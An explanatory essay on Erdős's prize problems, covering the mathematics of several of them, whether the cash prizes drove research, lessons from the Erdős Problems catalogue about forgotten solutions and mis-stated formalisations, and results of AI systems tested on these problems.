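Erdős asked in 1946 for the smallest number of different distances among n points in the plane. A line of 100 equally spaced points has 99 different distances, while a 10 × 10 square grid has only 50. For large n, a square grid has about n/√(log n) distances, up to a constant factor. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can do much better, and he offered $500 for the problem.

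Erdős could prove only that n points must determine at least about √n different distances. He took a point P at a corner of the smallest convex polygon that contains the set, so that all the other points lie on one side of a line through P. If they lie at t different distances from P, they fall on t half-circles centered at P, and one of these holds at least (n − 1)/t points. The distances from the first point along that half-circle to the others on it are all different. The set therefore has at least t different distances and at least (n − 1)/t − 1, and whatever t is, the larger of these is at least about √n.

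Over the next six decades, others raised the exponent from 0.5 to about 0.864. In 2010, Larry Guth and Nets Katz announced a proof of a bound of n/log n. They started from an idea of György Elekes and Micha Sharir. If two points are as far apart as two others, a rotation or shift of the plane carries the first pair onto the second. Elekes and Sharir represented each such motion as a point in three-dimensional space, and all the motions that carry one given point to another as a line. The n points give n² lines, and each pair of equal distances becomes a crossing of two of them.

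To count the crossings, Guth and Katz chose a polynomial whose zeros form a surface that cuts space into many cells, each containing few crossing points. A line that does not lie in a surface of degree D meets it at most D times, so it passes through at most D + 1 of the roughly D³ cells, which keeps the number of crossings within the cells low. They used algebraic geometry to handle the lines in the surface, and showed that at most about n³ log n pairs of pairs can have equal distances. If there are t distinct distances, at least about n⁴/t pairs of pairs must match, so t is at least about n/log n.

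Polynomials were new to the distance problem but had already been used on related ones. In 2008 Zeev Dvir had surprised mathematicians with a very short polynomial proof of a problem about lines in finite spaces, and Guth and Katz had applied a similar method to lines in ordinary space. Their work on distances added the technique of cutting space into cells, which has become much more important than the distance problem that made it famous. Others have used it for many problems about how points, lines and curves meet, and Guth later brought it to harmonic analysis, where it improved estimates of how waves can concentrate.

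By Erdős's terms, though, Guth and Katz had not earned the $500. The remaining gap is a factor of √(log n), which is less than 4 for a million points. In late 2025, Erdős Problems still listed the question as open but "nearly solved". A related problem, also worth $500, is whether some single point must have almost as many different distances to the others. The best known exponent for that problem is still 0.864, because Guth and Katz count matches over the whole set, which does not pick out any one point.

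### A sequence that cannot stay balanced

The discrepancy problem concerns infinite sequences in which each term is +1 or −1. Erdős conjectured that, for every such sequence and every bound C, there is some step size k for which the terms at positions k, 2k, 3k and so on, added up to some stopping point, give a total larger than C in absolute value. He offered the $500 prize in the 1950s, according to the American Mathematical Society blog post *That Time Terence Tao Won $500 From Paul Erdős* (2015).

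With C = 1, one can settle the matter by hand. The following eleven terms keep every total between −1 and 1:

+ − − + − + + − − + +

No sequence of twelve terms can stay within the bound. To do so, the terms for each step size must cancel in consecutive pairs. Suppose the first term is +. The second must then be −, the fourth + and the third −, and continuing this way forces the sixth to be + and the ninth −. The twelfth must then be − to cancel the sixth when counting in sixes, but + to cancel the ninth when counting in threes.

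Even C = 2 is far too large for this kind of reasoning. In January 2010 Gowers began Polymath5, an open collaboration run on a blog and a wiki. Its participants used computers to find sequences of more than 1,100 terms that stayed within the bound of 2. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa of the University of Liverpool encoded the question as a logic problem and gave it to a program that solves such problems. The program found a sequence of 1,160 terms and proved that 1,161 is impossible. The proof, which settled only C = 2, took up 13 gigabytes.

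The problem is hard partly because some sequences come very close to being counterexamples. In one, a term is +1 if the last nonzero digit of its position in base three is 1, and −1 if that digit is 2. The sum of the first n terms equals the number of 1s in n written in base three, which is at most 13 for n up to a million. Other step sizes give no larger sums, because the term at position ab is the product of the terms at a and b. The sum of the first n terms at any step size therefore equals, up to sign, the sum of the first n terms of the whole sequence.

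The Polymath participants noticed that such multiplicative sequences often turned up in their computer searches. As part of the project, Tao showed that it would be enough to prove a version of the conjecture for multiplicative sequences whose terms can be complex numbers of size 1. The collaboration made little further progress, and activity died down. In 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł made a breakthrough in the study of multiplicative sequences over short intervals, and Tao began to work with their methods. Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, suggested a connection with the discrepancy problem, which Tao doubted at first but then found to work.

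Tao's proof depends on a weaker, averaged form of the Elliott conjecture, which predicts that the terms of most multiplicative sequences have little correlation with their neighbours. Without this correlation, running totals behave somewhat like a random walk and cannot stay within a fixed bound. The argument doesn't cover sequences that closely imitate a repeating pattern, like the one in base three, so Tao handled them separately. To prove the averaged conjecture, he invented a method based on entropy, a measure of information. He and Joni Teräväinen later applied this method to other questions about multiplicative sequences.

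AMS also quotes Gowers as saying that such collaborative projects "often provoke me to have thoughts I wouldn't have had otherwise", even when the link to what somebody else had written is hard to identify. A prize for the first full answer gives nothing to the people who supply those earlier ideas. If fifty contributors had shared the $500 equally, each would have received $10.

### Solved problems that led nowhere in particular

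Kovač, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, describes the work on one Erdős problem he helped solve as "probably not a part of a bigger research program". In 1983 Erdős asked which shapes of area 1 one can always find with their corners in a set of infinite area. Kovač and Bruno Predojević proved in 2024 that such a set always contains the corners of a quadrilateral of area 1 that lie on a common circle, but need not contain the corners of a convex polygon of area 1 with equal sides. Junnosuke Koizumi then solved the three remaining parts of the problem.

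He has the same opinion of a result on Egyptian fractions, which are sums of different fractions with 1 on top. One way to approximate a number from below with two such fractions is to take the largest one below the number, then the largest one below the remainder. For 11/24, this greedy method gives 1/3 + 1/9, or about 0.444, but 1/4 + 1/5 is closer, at 0.45. Erdős and Graham suggested that for almost all numbers the greedy method might be best once one uses enough fractions. Kovač proved that this is true for almost none. A few people have continued the comparison.

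Other problems in his talk fall in between. Erdős and Graham asked whether every colouring of the plane with finitely many colours must contain a rectangle of area 1 whose corners all have the same colour. Kovač found a colouring with 25 colours that has no such rectangle. This led him to related results in higher dimensions, some of which used tools he had been developing for years. He advises others to connect any problem they solve to their earlier research. Some of the research that follows an Erdős problem may therefore depend more on the solver's skills and interests than on the problem.

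Kovač made his judgements only a year or two after most of the proofs, and Szemerédi's theorem might also have looked isolated in 1976. But very few mathematical results lead to as much later work as that theorem did. Having a prize also doesn't neatly distinguish the problems that proved influential. The catalogue Erdős Problems lists a prize of only $100 for a question about how many lines n points must determine, which József Beck and, independently, Szemerédi and William Trotter settled in 1983. Szemerédi and Trotter's theorem on how often points and lines can meet became one of the most useful results in the field. The catalogue lists no prize for Erdős and Nicolaas de Bruijn's question about lines through exactly two points, yet Green and Tao's 2013 solution for large sets revealed an unexpected link with cubic curves.

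### Did the prizes cause the research?

The four problems are famous because work on them turned out well, and they make up only about 0.3 per cent of the catalogue. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes the collection as ranging from minor curiosities to central open problems. When Adamczewski and Bloom needed problems of real interest and difficulty, Bloom chose 68, about 10 per cent of the open ones. Epoch AI calls his choice "highly subjective", and he judged the problems' interest before anyone knew what solving them would lead to. His selection still suggests that a sponsor who copied Erdős's full range of problems, rather than only the best-known ones, should expect mostly modest results.

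Comparing only priced problems would not remove this bias, because Erdős set the prices by how important or hard he thought the problems were. He also had reason to care about these questions long before he put a price on them. In 1949 he was reviewing known results on prime gaps, including one of his own from the 1930s. Other number theorists took an early interest in such questions too, including van der Corput, who was studying evenly spaced primes in the 1930s.

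The timing also suggests that money was not the main cause. Erdős paid Szemerédi in 1974, so the $1,000 cannot have motivated Furstenberg, Gowers, or Green and Tao, who did much of the work that made the theorem influential. The $10,000 for prime gaps was on offer from at least 1979, and for 35 years the only progress was slightly larger constants. Then two teams succeeded within the same month, shortly after the necessary tools had appeared. The prize was still $10,000, which was worth less by then because of inflation. Tao told Quanta Magazine that unanswered basic questions about primes "taunt you" after a while. He also thought it was "kind of cool" to have solved his first Erdős prize problem, which sounds more like pride in the distinction than interest in a $2,000 share of the prize.

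Erdős also happened to favor problems about finite graphs and sets, which matter far more now that computers are widespread than they did in the 1930s. Kovač quotes the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, who observed in 2018 that Erdős's reputation and the respect for discrete mathematics had risen enormously, partly because of computer science. Erdős's problems would probably have become more important even if he had offered no money for them.

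Larger prizes have not reliably produced answers either. Thomas recalls that in 2000 two publishers offered $1 million to anyone who could prove by the end of 2002 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but nobody won it. In 1972, however, Stanisław Mazur gave Per Enflo a live goose for solving a celebrated problem in analysis. Thomas thinks that mathematicians who offer prizes are mostly trying to draw their colleagues' attention to a question, and that the rewards reflect enthusiasm and an offbeat sense of humour. If so, a prize could still have an effect, but a token one might work about as well as $500.

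The cash may still have had an effect, for example by attracting a student who happened to see that a problem carried a prize of a few hundred dollars. Letters or diaries from the time would be good evidence if they showed that people chose a problem because of its prize, especially if those people never solved it. An increase in a prize would also be a plausible explanation if several people took up the problem soon afterward and nothing else about it had changed. But Erdős tended to raise prizes when he had learned that a problem was harder than he thought, and he announced the new sums in papers that also reminded readers of the problem.

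A sponsor could learn more by assigning prizes at random. Suppose it published a list of 400 open problems of similar difficulty and attached $500 to half of them. If people solved 10 per cent of the problems without a prize and 20 per cent of those with one, the sponsor would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. It would pay $20,000 for 40 solutions. With only 50 problems in each group, a result of five solutions against ten could easily be luck. To separate the effect of the money from that of the honour, the sponsor could promise a framed certificate to anyone who solved one of the problems without a prize.

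Erdős never ran such a trial, and one started now would measure a different effect from the one he had. Many people working through the catalogue today use AI, so a prize might mainly influence which problems they give to a model. The trial would also count solutions without measuring their later importance, which took decades to become clear for Szemerédi's proof.

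## What the catalogue shows about prices, lost solutions and faulty statements

There is no randomised trial of Erdős's prizes, so the best data on his problems come from the catalogue, which records the status of more than 1,200 of them and lists a prize wherever he is recorded as offering one. It provides little evidence about what the money achieved. But people working through the list have found forgotten solutions and wrongly stated problems, and a sponsor of bounties would encounter both.

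### How the list grew

Bloom found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had merely forgotten. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use and put it online mainly so that he could read it anywhere, as he told Quanta Magazine. The list began with a couple of hundred problems, and ChatGPT wrote the code for the site. He hoped that modern methods would resolve many obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

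Bloom doesn't try to list every question Erdős asked. According to his FAQ, a problem qualifies if Erdős offered a prize for it or included it in a standalone list of problems. Other questions usually have to be understandable and interesting on their own, which excludes questions about whether a long technical lemma can be improved. He calls his aim "personal and subjective". He also rewords problems he finds unclear or long-winded, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the meaning. Where Erdős's words allow several readings, Bloom picks the most sensible one. This editing matters for bounties because nobody can fairly claim one until someone has decided what the question is.

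The table shows how the list has grown since. The April 2025 figures come from Kovač, those for the end of October 2025 from *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), and those for August 2026 from Quanta Magazine. The other two rows come from the catalogue's public data file, which Willems charts in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Date | Problems listed | Resolved | Share resolved |
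|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 946 | 333 | 35.2% |
| September 2025 | 992 | 352 | 35.5% |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 38.0% |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 46.4% |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 47.2% |

The row for 31 October 2025 counts every problem not labelled "open", so it may include a few special cases that the other rows leave out.

From September 2025 to mid-October 2026, the file records 177 status changes to "resolved". Yet the number of unresolved problems rose from 640 to 645 because the list kept growing. Of the 576 resolved problems, 336 have proofs, 139 have disproofs, and the rest have some other kind of answer. Since disproofs are that common, Erdős was sensible to offer the same sum for a proof or a disproof on most of his problems.

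### More activity without more money

Bloom says in the FAQ that he will not pay the prize to someone who solves a problem. The prizes come from elsewhere and had been on offer for decades before he started. The UC San Diego site had displayed some of them since 2010. New money therefore cannot explain any rise in activity after 2023, and inflation had reduced the value of the old prizes.

Activity did rise. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved, or between five and six a month. In April 2025 Kovač noted that the catalogue listed 58 preprints from the previous 16 months that solved or partly solved its problems. But some of the solutions behind the 111 changes were years old, and somebody had only just noticed or checked them. Some problems would also have been solved anyway, so it would help to know how many Erdős problems people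 were solving each year before 2023.

In August 2025, Bloom let visitors comment on each problem. Over roughly the next 13 months, the rate of status changes more than doubled, to about 13 a month. Comments probably helped, but OpenAI released GPT-5 also in August, and Willems's monthly figures are very uneven: 28 changes in October 2025, 3 in November, 21 in December and 28 in January. Visitors could comment in all of those months, so something else must explain much of the variation, and better AI models are the obvious candidate.

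The site's comments led to a collaboration between Wouter van Doorn and Terence Tao. Van Doorn works for a customer service company and once almost finished a master's degree in mathematics at a Belgian university. In October 2025 he left the first comment on problem 1102, which concerns whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, and a few weeks later he posted some progress. Tao objected, van Doorn defended his argument, and Tao conceded. Van Doorn told Quanta Magazine that the collaboration could not have happened without the site and its comments section, and that Bloom had "changed my life". He did not mention prizes. He is one of the site's most prolific commenters, so his experience is hardly typical.

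Tao's own explanation, which Kovač quotes from 2024, was that a database lowers the "friction" of finding an interesting question and learning its latest status. People can then scan many problems for ones they can solve quickly, instead of thinking for years about one or two. This explanation also has nothing to do with money. Tao sometimes looked at a random problem on the site for fun. A few times this led to a paper, but more often he saw why the problem was hard and gave up.

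A good list may also make prizes more effective, because someone who would never have opened a 1979 conference volume can now see the $500 next to the question. The effects of the list and the cash are therefore hard to separate fully. But the prizes were offered for decades without the list, and activity grew once it appeared, so a sponsor with little money would probably do better to spend it first on collecting and wording good questions.

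### Why solved rates by price would mislead

Comparing the shares of problems with and without prizes that people have resolved can mislead about the effect of prizes. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (Alexeev and Mixon, 2025) counts only three problems with a known prize above $1,000. One of them, on prime gaps, has been solved. That is 33 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the whole catalogue, but the difference doesn't show that large prizes put mathematicians off.

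Three problems are too few to support any conclusion, and even in a larger sample it would be hard to separate the effect of a prize from the effect of difficulty, because Erdős generally offered more for problems he thought were harder. The following table uses invented figures to show how this could distort a comparison. Suppose that, without prizes, people resolve 60 per cent of easy problems and 20 per cent of hard ones, and that most of the problems given prizes are hard.

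| Group | Share of problems that are hard | Easy ones resolved | Hard ones resolved | All resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpriced | 20% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Priced, if money has no effect | 80% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Priced, if money adds 10 points | 80% | 70% | 30% | 38% |

In the last row, the money helps with both easy and hard problems, yet the overall rate for priced problems is still 14 points lower than for unpriced ones. Correcting for this requires knowing how hard each problem was before anyone solved it, and the price is often the best available record of that.

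Comparing solution rates at different prices can also mislead, because Erdős raised some prizes when nobody solved the problem. Suppose 100 problems all start at $50. People solve 40, Erdős raises the prize for the other 60 to $500, and people later solve 20 of those. A table by final price would show that people had solved every $50 problem but only a third of the $500 ones, even if the money had no effect on their work. The prize for the Erdős–Faber–Lovász conjecture rose from $50 to $500 in this way.

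The rules for inclusion also distort the comparison between priced and unpriced problems. Every problem with a recorded price qualifies for the catalogue, even if it is uninteresting, while most others have to interest Bloom or appear on one of Erdős's own lists. According to Willems, 54 problems added between September 2025 and October 2026 had already been resolved when they joined the list. Leaving them out would lower the share resolved from 47.2 to about 44.7 per cent. If most of these problems were unpriced, they would make unpriced problems look easier to solve than they are.

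### Answers that people had forgotten

All of these comparisons also assume that the problems listed as open are still unsolved. Bloom warns visitors not to rely on this and advises them to search the literature before investing much effort. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that Szemerédi had solved it in a 1976 paper whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", didn't identify the problem.

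Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that Sawhney came across problem 339 in the catalogue in October 2025 and thought it too straightforward to be open. The problem comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Graham that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations, so checking them all would have taken a very long time. Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the problem, and it found a published solution on the first attempt.

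He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then had GPT-5 search for answers to every problem labelled open. The searches, described in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, found published solutions to ten problems, counting one half of a two-part question, and notable partial results on ten more. They also led to the correction of a misprint in problem 1041.

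Some of these answers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. Problem 515 asks about integrals of certain functions along a path to infinity. A 1984 paper on a broader class of functions answers the question but uses different vocabulary and doesn't mention Erdős or his question. Problem 1043 concerns the region of the plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether this region must cast a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. Christian Pommerenke had found a region whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction, but he mentioned it in a brief comment between two theorems in 1961. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

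Sawhney and Sellke never saw GPT-5 invent a reference during these searches, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. In a different experiment in the same collection, GPT-5 produced two false claims, that a researcher had once posted the question on a website and that the researcher had received an answer there. A false reference is easy to expose because anyone can look it up.

Trusting a search that finds nothing is riskier. Bloom, Tao and others began to report on the site when AI models had failed to find a solution to a problem, and Sawhney and Sellke call such reports a "soft certificate" that none exists in print. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, a public wiki tracking AI work on the catalogue had entries for 57 problems on which AI had obtained a result with little human help and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone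 found such work after the AI result. So for about three in ten of these problems, the result was less new than it first appeared. This proportion is approximate because the entries include partial and mistaken results and some problems may appear in both groups.

Problem 333, on sums of sets of whole numbers, is the most embarrassing example of a lost solution. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student who had been working on the catalogue with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof by GPT-5.2. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that an AI model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had made a similar mistake before, called it "quite gut-wrenching" and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

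Forgotten answers also make it harder to count what AI has achieved. In February 2026 Howlett reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly by searching the literature. But Willems's monthly figures show only 88 changes to resolved from October to the end of February, with or without AI. Another 24 problems were already resolved when they joined the list, so Howlett's figure probably includes some of those, or some partial results.

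### A $1,000 question with an answer from 1947

One of the forgotten answers, to Problem 707, would have been worth $1,000. The problem concerns Sidon sets, sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. For example, {1, 2, 5} is a Sidon set because its differences are 1, 3 and 4, but {1, 2, 3} is not, because 2 − 1 = 3 − 2.

A perfect difference set has a stronger property. Its differences, counted around a clock with v hours, include every number from 1 to v − 1 exactly once. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the set {1, 2, 4} gives 1, 2 and 3 going forwards and 6, 5 and 4 going backwards. A set of q + 1 numbers has q(q + 1) differences, counting both directions, so v must equal q² + q + 1.

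Erdős conjectured that one can always add numbers to a finite Sidon set to make it a perfect difference set on a clock of some size. This interested him because perfect difference sets are about as dense as Sidon sets can be. If the conjecture held, he could have enlarged one repeatedly to build an infinite Sidon set that kept returning to the greatest possible density. He repeated the conjecture in at least 16 papers published from 1976 to 1997, and in 1980 he offered $1,000 for a proof or disproof.

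Alexeev and Mixon disproved the conjecture with the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. Their argument uses results on finite geometries that Reinhold Baer proved in the 1940s. Suppose these five numbers belong to a perfect difference set with q + 1 members. If q is odd, Baer's results imply that at most two members have doubles that are also in the set. But 1, 2 and 4 all have this property, because 2, 4 and 8 are in the set, so q must be even. For even q, if two members have the property, every member does. The double of 8, which is 16, must therefore be in the set. But 16 − 13 = 4 − 1, and the same difference cannot occur twice in a perfect difference set.

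The counterexample needs the number 13, because {1, 2, 4, 8} alone can be extended to a perfect difference set. On a clock with 73 hours, the nine powers of two from 1 to 256 form one. However, {1, 2, 4, 8} is a counterexample to the version Erdős gave in 1980, in which q has to be prime. The only even prime is 2, and a perfect difference set with q = 2 has just three members.

While writing up their result, Alexeev and Mixon looked for evidence about a different conjecture and came across a 1947 paper by Marshall Hall. Just after one of his theorems, Hall remarked that the set {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4} "may not be so extended". Hall published this counterexample to Erdős's conjecture 29 years before Erdős first posed it. Richard Guy's standard reference book, *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*, cites Hall's paper two sentences before presenting the conjecture as unsolved.

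AI models could not find Hall's remark, even when Alexeev and Mixon told them it existed. The two suspect that a paywall kept all but the first page of the paper out of the training data. They also think that people who work on Erdős problems tend to know analytic number theory better than Hall's field, combinatorial design theory. Both explanations are plausible, and neither would be unique to this problem.

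In 45 years the prize did not lead anyone to report the answer in Hall's paper, although any reader who recognised the question could have written to Erdős or Graham. Alexeev and Mixon would not be entitled to the money either, under the rule against paying for a result that somebody has already published. That is fair to Hall, but a sponsor who mainly wants the answer might do well to offer a smaller reward for finding one in print.

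### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Alexeev and Mixon were baffled that nobody had accepted Hall's answer, and wondered whether his proof had a flaw. To be certain, they had ChatGPT write a Lean proof of both his counterexample and their own. This took about a week full-time and produced more than 6,000 lines, which an ordinary laptop can check in less than half a minute.

Google DeepMind had already published formal statements of the conjecture. One of them was meant to cover clocks of any size, but it accidentally included a clock with zero hours. In Lean, counting modulo zero is ordinary counting, which never wraps round, and there the conjecture is true. If a difference d is missing from the set, one can add x and x + d, with x so large that no difference occurs twice. Repeating this forever fills in every difference. The formal statement was therefore true while Erdős's conjecture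 was false, and Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong answer. The current version, in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 707*, requires the modulus to be greater than zero.

The formal version of the subset sums conjecture had to exclude zero for a similar reason. Lean can check a proof, but not whether it proves the intended statement, and this matters more as machine checking spreads. By October 2026, 313 of the 576 resolved problems had a solution in Lean, according to Willems, and the file still marked the wording of 11 problems as ambiguous.

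In problem 124, the gap was in Erdős's own wording. He asked whether, given several bases such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once. He required the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, to add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does for 3, 4 and 7. In late November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean, built by the startup Harmonic, proved that the answer is yes.

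The proof turned out to be short. It starts by listing all the powers in order of size, as 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, guarantees that every whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if no entry exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. For each base d, the powers smaller than a given entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, they therefore add up to at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

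Erdős had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, where the powers start higher, so the list contains no 1s and the argument fails at the first step. He left this restriction out of two problem collections the following year. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", and that nobody noticed until Aristotle solved the weaker problem within hours.

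Bloom discussed the result on a forum for Lean users, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). He accepted that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, but he rated it no harder than a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős might have known the easy argument and miswritten the question, though it would then be odd that the 1996 paper did not mention the argument. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried the problem in the nearly 30 years it had been open. He had not done so himself, but had just put it on the site and moved on. The age of an open problem is therefore poor evidence of its difficulty unless people have been working on it.

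If problem 124 had carried a $500 bounty, Harmonic would have earned it under the literal terms of the offer. The sponsor would have received a correct answer to a question of little interest, and the harder question would have remained open.

Users of the catalogue handled a similar case better a few weeks later. Problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where 5! means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. If a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, then 720 divides 1,440, and a + b − n is 2. Without further conditions the question is trivial, because the two products are equal whenever a = n, and a + b − n is then b, which can be as large as one likes. Erdős must have intended some restriction, but the wording on the site did not make clear exactly what it was.

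*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Barreto posted a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the question, but after discussing what Erdős had probably meant, people on the forum agreed to treat it as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also handle the reading they had agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a proof of that version. The new proof shows that for any chosen multiple of log n, there are infinitely many examples in which a + b − n is close to that multiple, even if a and b both have to stay well below n.

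The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. It is then enough to show that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example above, m is 3 and k is 2, and 10 divides 20. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides the second of these numbers equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. Most values of m produce plenty of carries for every small prime, and the proof shows that some value always produces enough for all of them at once.

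The user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for an earlier solution to 728 and found none. Sothanaphan therefore describes 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own, but acknowledges that an older proof might still turn up. The methods were close to existing ones, and within days Carl Pomerance obtained a very similar result by extending related work he had published in 2015.

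Faulty statements also occur outside Erdős's problems. Vaught's conjecture, a famous problem in logic, is that a certain kind of count never falls strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of points on a line. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, rejected an existing formal version because it follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, the assumption that no such intermediate size exists. A solver could have assumed the hypothesis and given a one-line proof without learning anything about the logic that makes the problem interesting.

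Some practical checks can catch such errors. Alexeev and Mixon proved simple facts from their Lean definitions, such as that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set, to check that the definitions meant what they intended. Google DeepMind's file includes similar checks on small examples such as {1, 2, 4} on the seven-hour clock. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs described in *From Solvers to Research*, uses a program to confirm that each proof proves its formal statement and an AI model to compare that statement with a description in ordinary language.

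None of these methods can establish what the person who asked the question wanted to know. A group of interested strangers settled that for problem 728 within about a day, but no money depended on their decision. If $1,000 had been at stake, Barreto would have had a reason to argue that his first proof was enough. A sponsor can reduce the risk of a dispute by publishing a few worked examples with the question and naming in advance someone to decide whether a proof answers the question or only exploits its wording.

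## Systematic tests of AI on Erdős problems

The proofs of problems 124 and 728 show that AI can resolve Erdős problems, but not how often it fails. The failure rate matters to anyone who offers a bounty today, because many solvers will use AI and somebody has to pay for the failed attempts.

Tao criticizes most of the public evidence. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay for that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he objects that "successes are announced and failures are not". People who announce a result also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much a mathematician helped, and how close the problem was to published work. Any of these omissions can make a system look better than it is. For example, a single success is much weaker evidence of ability if it followed a thousand failures, and a mathematician's prompts may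 have supplied the decisive idea.

The public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which Tao started, is open to the first of these objections. It sorts results by what the AI did and by whether anyone has found the answer in earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* counted 57 results in the category for those without known precedent at the end of June 2026. Other categories cover literature searches and Lean versions of existing proofs. In February, in a passage that Human Progress quotes, Howlett had mentioned at least two original proofs that a model produced with little human input. The number of entries has clearly grown, but either better models or many more attempts could explain the growth. Nobody has to report a failure, so we don't know how many attempts it took to produce the 57 results.

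*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) has the same limitation. It gathers recent papers that claim to settle open problems with AI, and about a dozen of the claims concern questions associated with Erdős. It presents the claims as evidence of the kinds of problems people claim to solve, not as a definitive count of problems solved by AI.

Three tests provide better evidence because the people who ran them chose a list of problems in advance and reported the result for every one.

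### Gemini on 700 open problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that the catalogue listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. An AI checker discarded most of them, and mathematicians graded the rest for correctness and looked for earlier solutions.

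| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers left after the AI check | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 28.6% |
| Correct answers | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to a meaningful reading of the question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions | 5 | 0.7% |

Even after the AI check, 137 of the 200 graded answers were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but settled nothing of interest, much like Aristotle's proof for problem 124. Of the remaining 13, eight matched solutions already in the literature.

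The last figure in the table was higher when Feng and colleagues published their results on 29 January 2026. Within a week, they had moved problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data and nobody recognises the source. They also conclude that the problems they dealt with had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

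Five out of 700 is a safer figure for the system's new solutions than 13 out of 700, because eight of the 13 problems were not really open. The count could fall again if someone finds another old paper with a solution. Neither figure is a reliable success rate on open problems, since an unknown number of the other 687 may not have been open either, and the AI checker may have thrown away some correct proofs.

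This test deals well with Tao's objection about unreported failures. It also addresses the overlap with earlier literature, as the correction to problem 935 shows. The system found its proofs without human guidance, but people had to sort the good ones from the bad. The published summary of the run doesn't give the computing cost.

The cost of grading would worry a sponsor. Mathematicians graded 40 answers for every new solution. If each answer took two hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour, grading would cost $4,000 per solution, far more than most of Erdős's prizes. First Proof, a separate test on unpublished research problems, also needed a lot of expert labour. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, two or three referees from a pool of thirty reviewed each of the 39 submissions in its second round.

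### A formal proof search over 353 statements

Google DeepMind avoided most of this grading in its next test by accepting only proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) covers all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems that Formal Conjectures, a public collection maintained by the company, contained in early February 2026. Volunteers had in effect chosen the problems by deciding what to formalise, which probably favoured problems that are easy to state in Lean.

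Their system used several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which wrote a Lean proof with gaps. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind had trained to prove olympiad problems in Lean, tried to fill the gaps. A cheaper Gemini model ranked the unfinished proofs by how promising they looked, and the copies mostly worked on the highest-ranked ones. A search ended when it produced a complete proof or after 3,000 working sessions. Lean then checked any complete proof, and experts on the team confirmed that the formal statement matched the original question.

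Problem 125 is an example of what such a search can find. It concerns two sets of whole numbers, those whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Erdős and three co-authors asked whether, for all large N, at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N are sums of one number from each set.

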